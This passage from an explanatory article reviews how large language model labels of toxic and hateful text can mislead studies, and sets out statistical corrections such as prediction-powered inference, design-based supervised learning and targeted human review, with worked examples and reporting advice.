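The hate-speech datasets had few details about the posts, so the researchers mostly compared groups they had made themselves, for instance by splitting posts by keyword, by length or at random. The rates could differ for the questions that researchers of online abuse usually ask, such as whether one community is more hateful than another.

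More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, about essays, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Giving the model examples or a more detailed description made little difference on average, although a rewording could change an individual result. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely.

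The 31% probably overstates how often a model seriously misleads researchers. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if the human labels give a result just inside the usual significance threshold and the model's labels give one just outside it, even if the two estimates are almost the same. When they tested the difference between the two estimates directly, it was significant in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions. They also didn't compare the models with a second set of human labels, which would change some conclusions too, as Yue's single raters did. On the other hand, they removed texts on which people had disagreed, which may have lowered the figure because models tend to do worse on those texts. All 18 models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

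### Model labels as training data

Researchers also use labels to train a classifier, which can then label millions of comments cheaply. Model labels have done well at this. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. The human labels cost $316 and GPT-5.2's cost $28, or about a tenth as much. (Filtering the comments by topic with Llama cost another $6.)

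The researchers used four small language models as starting points and trained each of them ten times. They then tested the classifiers on about 1,000 other comments with majority labels from several raters. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Starting point | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
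| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as people's for training classifiers, and clearly better in one case. The larger set produced the best classifier from three of the four base models, but german-bert did worse with it, for unclear reasons. The comparison is slightly unfair to people because only one crowd worker labelled each training comment, though paying several workers per comment would have made the human labels several times as expensive.

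Hakimi and colleagues attribute the success partly to their two-question prompt. With 3,800 labels, classifiers from every starting point scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher with this prompt than with a single broad question. The wording mattered less with the full set of labels, where the difference was at most 0.021. The choice of model also mattered. Classifiers trained on the full set of Qwen3.5's labels scored about the same as those trained on human labels.

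Training tolerates even errors because a classifier only has to learn which comments are more likely to be toxic than others. Imagine many comments of the same kind, such as plain insults or polite thanks. If the model's error rates are the same for every kind, then:

share of a kind that the model flags = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × share of that kind that is toxic

If insults were always toxic and thanks never were, a model with Haiku's error rates would flag 65% of insults and 19% of thanks. That gap is smaller than it should be, but the model still flags insults more often, so a classifier trained on enough of its labels can learn to rank insults above thanks. The researcher can then correct for over-flagging by raising the classifier's cut-off. More labels make this pattern easier to detect despite the errors, so a large set of cheap labels can beat a small set of expensive ones.

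Structured errors don't average out in this way, and a classifier will learn them. They may hardly affect its score if they are confined to a few comments. GPT-5.2 over-flagged comments on border control, for example, but Hakimi and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on the overall scores. In a study of which topics attract the most hostility, though, the same errors could push border control to the top of the list.

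The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had confidence above 90% in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels. If a moderation team sent only low-confidence cases to people for review, more of the classifier's mistakes would never reach a reviewer.

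## How can a study use model labels safely?

A researcher can have people label a random sample of the comments that the model labelled, measure how far the model's labels are from theirs, and adjust the result by that difference. This gives a sound estimate even with a poor model, but it may save very little human work.

### A corrected estimate, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of Yue's 1.25 million news comments is toxic, and can pay for human labels on 1,000 of them.

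1. The researcher chooses a model and a prompt using other labelled comments, and doesn't change them afterwards.
2. The model labels the whole corpus. Claude Haiku 5.5 flags 22.3% of it.
3. The researcher draws 1,000 comments at random from the whole corpus, and raters label them without seeing the model's answers.
4. For each of the 1,000, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the raters' label, counting toxic as 1 and non-toxic as 0. The result is 1 for a comment the model missed, −1 for one it over-flagged and 0 where the two agree.
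5. The researcher adds the average of these differences to the model's flag rate.

corrected estimate = model's flag rate in the corpus + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

With Haiku's error rates, a typical sample of 1,000 comments contains 27 missed comments and 174 over-flagged ones. The average difference is (27 − 174) ÷ 1,000, or −14.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22.3 − 14.7 = 7.6%, the same as the raters' figure for the corpus. The researcher can count unusable labels as either answer, as long as the same rule applies to the corpus and the sample, because the correction also removes any error the rule creates.

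The guide *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this kind of correction, two of which explain the steps above. The labelled comments must be comparable to the unlabelled ones, so a sample from one news site can't correct labels from another. The model must also be independent of the data in the analysis. If a researcher tuned the prompt on the same 1,000 comments, the model would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

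### How much human work do the model's labels save?

The corrected estimate is right on average, but any one sample will miss by some amount. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance ÷ number of human labels)

The variance of the human labels alone is 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.070, which gives a margin of 1.6 points. The variance of the differences in step 4 is the share of comments where the model and the raters disagree minus the square of the average difference, or 0.201 − 0.147² = 0.179, which gives a margin of 2.6 points. The researcher would have got a more precise answer by ignoring Haiku and reporting the share of the 1,000 comments that the raters called toxic.

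Haiku makes the estimate worse because it disagrees with the raters on 201 comments in a thousand, while the raters call only 76 toxic. The differences therefore vary more than the labels they are supposed to improve. As Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) explain in *PPI++*, the solution is to give the model's labels less weight:

weighted estimate = toxic share in the sample + weight × (model's flag rate in the corpus − model's flag rate in the sample)

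A weight of 1 gives the first formula again, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. (The exact formula also allows for the sample's size relative to the corpus, which makes no difference here.) For Haiku this is:

weight = 0.076 × 0.924 × (0.651 − 0.188) ÷ (0.223 × 0.777) = 0.0325 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 0.19

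Suppose Haiku flags 24.0% of the comments in a random sample and the raters call 8.0% toxic. Haiku flags only 22.3% of the corpus, so the sample probably contains slightly too many toxic comments. Subtracting the full 1.7-point difference reduces the estimate to 6.3%, which is too low. Giving the difference a weight of 0.19 reduces the estimate by 0.3 points, to 7.7%.

The weighted margin is 1.57 points, compared with 1.64 for the human labels alone. Without Haiku, the researcher would need about 1,095 human labels instead of 1,000 to achieve the same precision, so Haiku's labels on 1.25 million comments replace about 95 human ones.

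With a model that agreed better with the raters, a study would need fewer human labels. If the model flagged as many comments as the raters did, the proportion of labels saved would equal its squared kappa. The highest kappa of any large language model on these comments was 0.33, which would mean about 11% fewer human labels. Two smaller classifiers reached 0.71, which would mean about half as many, but their training data included labels from the same archive.

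In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) found that model labels added little to human labels when estimating the share of toxic texts. Flan-UL2, now an old model, labelled 500 texts for toxicity and was right on only 56.6% of them. The estimate from its uncorrected labels was off by about 35 percentage points. The typical error was 5.0 points with 100 human labels alone, and 4.9 with a correction that combined both sets of labels. On misinformation, where the model was right 77.6% of the time, the correction reduced the error from 5.0 to 4.3.

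Keeping the probabilities behind a model's answers may help a little more. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that doing so can materially affect the precision of a corrected result. But if a study only needs to estimate how common toxic speech is with a model like Haiku, paying raters to label a random sample is simpler and almost as good.

### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

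The correction above is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a set of methods that combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. The original version gave the model's predictions full weight, while PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data. Both work for regression, so a researcher can correct a trend or a difference between groups in the same way. Both assume that the comments labelled by humans are a random sample, with every comment equally likely to be chosen.

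With a large enough sample, 95% of PPI++'s intervals will contain the value that the raters' labels would give for the whole corpus, however bad the model is. Its intervals are never wider than those from the human labels alone. The guarantee does not cover whether the raters were right.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, lets a researcher sample some comments more heavily than others. The researcher must know each comment's chance of selection, and no comment's chance can be zero. The method first trains a program to predict the human label from the model's label and other details, such as the author's party. It always predicts a comment's label using human labels from other comments, so that it can't simply memorise the answer. It then gives each comment a new label:

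corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ chance of selection

Posts without a human label keep their predicted label. Suppose people label a random 100 of 10,000 posts, so each post's chance of selection is 0.01. A post with a predicted label of 0.3 that raters call toxic gets a corrected label of 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.01, or 70.3. If they call it non-toxic, it gets −29.7. These values fall far outside the 0-to-1 range because each labelled post stands in for 100 posts. The positive and negative corrections cancel out on average if 30% of such posts are toxic, and otherwise they shift the average label to the true share. The researcher then uses the corrected labels in an ordinary regression.

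Using uncorrected labels is risky even when the model is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction method needs the whole corpus to be available when sampling starts. It also corrects toxicity only as an outcome, so it wouldn't suit a study that used toxicity to predict something else, such as whether people leave a forum.

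Valid intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining or replacing model labels with human ones, including design-based supervised learning. Corrections of this kind reduced false discoveries to the intended level, but the share of real differences that a study missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. False discoveries stayed at around 10% when researchers used only 100 human labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction.

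### Why overall error rates can't correct a trend

A common shortcut uses the human sample only to estimate the model's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). The researcher then works backwards from the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For Haiku this gives (0.223 − 0.188) ÷ 0.463, or 7.6%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the researcher had taken the rates from another corpus where Haiku's false-positive rate was 17.0% instead of 18.8%, the estimate would have been 11.0%.

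For a trend, the same approach means dividing the slope by TPR − FPR. This reverses the shrinkage that evenly spread errors cause. But Haiku's false rise of 0.93 points per reply level comes mostly from uneven errors, and dividing by 0.463 enlarges their effect too:

corrected trend = raters' trend + (distortion from uneven errors ÷ 0.463)

The "corrected" rise is 2.02 points per level, more than twice the original. Prediction-powered inference avoids this error because it uses the difference between the two labels on each sampled comment and the comment's depth in the thread. Together, these can show that Haiku over-flags deep replies most, which two overall error rates can't.

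Haiku's trend was one of many such cases. Yue simulated the shortcut with 2,000 human labels for 471 combinations of labeller, corpus and finding. In 89% of them, the corrected 95% interval contained the raters' value less than 90% of the time, and in half of them it never or almost never did. Where Yue could calculate a correction, it moved the estimate further from the raters' value in 56% of cases. A researcher could fix the shortcut by estimating the error rates separately at each depth, but would need enough human labels at every depth.

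### Choosing which comments people label

A random sample contains few of the comments that matter most for some findings. The relation between a thread's length and its toxic share, for example, depends heavily on comments in short threads, and 250 random comments may include only a handful of toxic ones from there. Yue designed a method called Threadsafe that sends raters more of the comments that can change the result:

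1. The model and some cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample, which uses a tenth of the budget.
3. A simple program learns to predict the human labels from the scores and each comment's place in the conversation.
4. People label the rest of the sample in four waves. A comment's chance of selection rises with its influence on the finding and with the program's uncertainty about its label, and the program learns from the new labels after each wave.
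5. The researcher adds up the predictions and corrects them with the human labels, dividing each difference by the comment's chance of selection.

With equal influence, a comment that the model rates as 50% likely to be toxic is about 2.3 times as likely to be selected as one it rates as 5% likely. At least a tenth of each wave is chosen at random, so every comment has a chance of being selected. Yue proves that estimates of trends are right on average whatever scores the model gives, even if someone designed those scores to make the method fail.

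Yue compared the methods in simulated audits on corpora where every comment already had a human label. Each method could use only some of those labels, and Yue checked how often its 95% interval contained the value from all of them. The findings included trends with reply depth and thread length, and the same trends in a labeller's false positives:

| Method | Choice of comments | Intervals that contained the raters' value, 250 labels | Lowest for any combination | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
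|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | random | 90.3% | 59% | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | random | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Design-based supervised learning | random | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Active inference | influence and the model's uncertainty | 94.4% | 85% | 0.81 |
| Threadsafe | influence and learned uncertainty | 94.9% | 92% | 1 |

The interval widths are for trends in the human labels, with 1,000 to 8,000 labels. PPI++'s guarantee holds only for large samples, and 250 comments were evidently too few for some of these findings. The comparison is slightly unfair to design-based supervised learning, which allows uneven sampling but had to use a random sample here. Its users could gain much of Threadsafe's advantage by sampling more comments from short threads. Yue also chose Threadsafe's settings on the same corpora, though its intervals were equally reliable for four classifiers that Yue had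 not used to design it.

On the news comments, Threadsafe's margin for the depth trend is 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend. Whether toxic comments attract toxic replies is harder to measure, because people have to label both the comment and the reply. Detecting that a labeller had distorted this finding usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and in six of 14 cases 16,000 were not enough.

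These figures assume that each label is a settled majority vote. With one new rater per comment, the intervals are 1.53 times as wide, and with three they are 1.16 times as wide. Starting with three raters and adding two more when they disagree makes the intervals 1.07 times as wide and requires an average of 3.6 raters per comment.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a sampling method for studies of how different groups judge the same texts. It collects more human labels from the demographic groups whose answers the model predicts worst. If researchers check their results as the labels arrive and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough, ordinary intervals are no longer reliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain reliable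 in this case for averages such as prevalence.

### Sending likely mistakes to people

Some researchers try to find and fix the model's mistakes so that individual texts are labelled correctly. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* did this for 124,757 conversations between programmers. Ministral, an open model with 14 billion parameters, labelled each conversation and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as escalation and subtle criticism. A separate classifier, trained on 898 human-labelled conversations, then used these scores to predict where Ministral was wrong.

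This classifier caught 69% of Ministral's errors by sending 80 of the 898 conversations to people. Choosing conversations by Ministral's stated confidence caught only 14%. Sending people the 87 conversations where Ministral and another model, Qwen3-14B, disagreed caught just 5%. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

The classifier picked out 1,874 conversations, or 1.5% of the full corpus. Two researchers read them in about 16 hours and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic conversations rose from 805 to 946.

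The researchers then checked a random sample of the conversations that the classifier had not picked out. Besides the seven non-toxic conversations among 200 that Ministral had labelled toxic, they found four toxic conversations among 4,800 that it had labelled non-toxic (0.08%). They extrapolate this to about 129 remaining errors and an accuracy of 99.9%.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every conversation non-toxic would be about 99.2% accurate. The two error rates imply that roughly 100 of the 129 errors are toxic conversations labelled non-toxic, which is about a tenth of all the toxic conversations in the corpus. This estimate is based on four cases, so the share of toxic conversations missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The reviewers of the 1,874 conversations saw Ministral's label and explanation, which may have made them less likely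 to disagree with it.

The random check makes the pipeline usable for measuring prevalence. The 1,874 conversations were the ones most likely to contain errors, so a researcher can infer little about the rest from them. With the random check, the researcher can add the missed conversations and subtract the false flags, which raises the estimated number of toxic conversations from 946 to about 1,020.

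### Certifying a classifier with an imperfect judge

A researcher who has trained a classifier may only need to know whether it makes few enough mistakes to use. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. People check a small number of the classifier's labels, and a model acting as a judge checks the same ones and many more. The human checks show how often the judge recognises a wrong label (its TPR) and how often it rejects a correct one (its FPR). The researcher then converts the highest acceptable error rate into the rate at which the judge would reject labels:

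judge's limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × acceptable error rate

Suppose the acceptable error rate is 25%, and the judge rejects 95% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. The limit on the share of labels the judge rejects is then 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 27.5%. The test lowers this limit to allow for chance, mainly because the judge's error rates are estimated from so few human checks. With 100 human checks, 10,000 checks by the judge and a classifier with a true error rate of 15%, the limit drops to about 23.7%. The judge would reject about 18.5% of the labels, so the classifier would pass.

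Feng and colleagues' formulas imply that that classifier would pass about 99% of the time, compared with about 79% if the researcher used only the 100 human checks. With a judge that had Haiku's error rates on news comments, it would pass only about 27% of the time. Using a judge this weak is therefore worse than using none, just as giving Haiku's labels full weight was worse than ignoring them.

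Feng and colleagues tried the test on two very small models that labelled toxic comments and hate speech, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The test kept the risk of passing a bad classifier at about 5%, and it did better than human checks alone when the judge was good enough. Methods based on prediction-powered inference often did better still, especially with poor judges, but the new test shows the judge's error rates, which helps a researcher decide whether to look for a better judge. Its guarantee is approximate and may be weaker when people find only a few wrong labels among their checks. It also treats the human answer as correct, which is a strong assumption for toxicity.

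### What to check and report

A random sample of 1,000 news comments also provides most of the checks that readers need, although it contains only about 76 toxic ones. That leaves Haiku's miss rate uncertain by about 11 points either way, compared with 2.5 points for its false-positive rate. A study should report:

- The exact model version and the dates of labelling. Otherwise, a change of model halfway through can look like a change in what people wrote.
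- The full prompt and settings, and how the researchers arrived at them. This makes it harder to try prompts until one gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tested. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) considers it unrealistic to report every prompt, and asks instead what the researchers changed and how it affected the output. It also asks them to publish the instructions they gave to raters, which would reveal a model and raters working from different definitions.
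- The model's flag rate next to the raters'. This shows at once when a model is much stricter or more lenient than people, as Haiku is.
- Both error rates, measured on the study's own corpus. Equal flag rates can hide large errors that cancel, as Zephyr's did on the hate-speech tweets.
- The error rates at each level of the variable under study, such as reply depth, site or target group. This catches false trends that kappa can't. Among non-toxic news comments, Haiku's flag rate rises by 1.02 points per reply level, while a single rater's rises by 0.01. The researcher may need to sample extra comments from rare levels to measure this.
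- The same figures for a single rater, judged against the majority of the others. Without them, readers may blame a model for disagreement that is normal among people, or excuse errors that people don't make.
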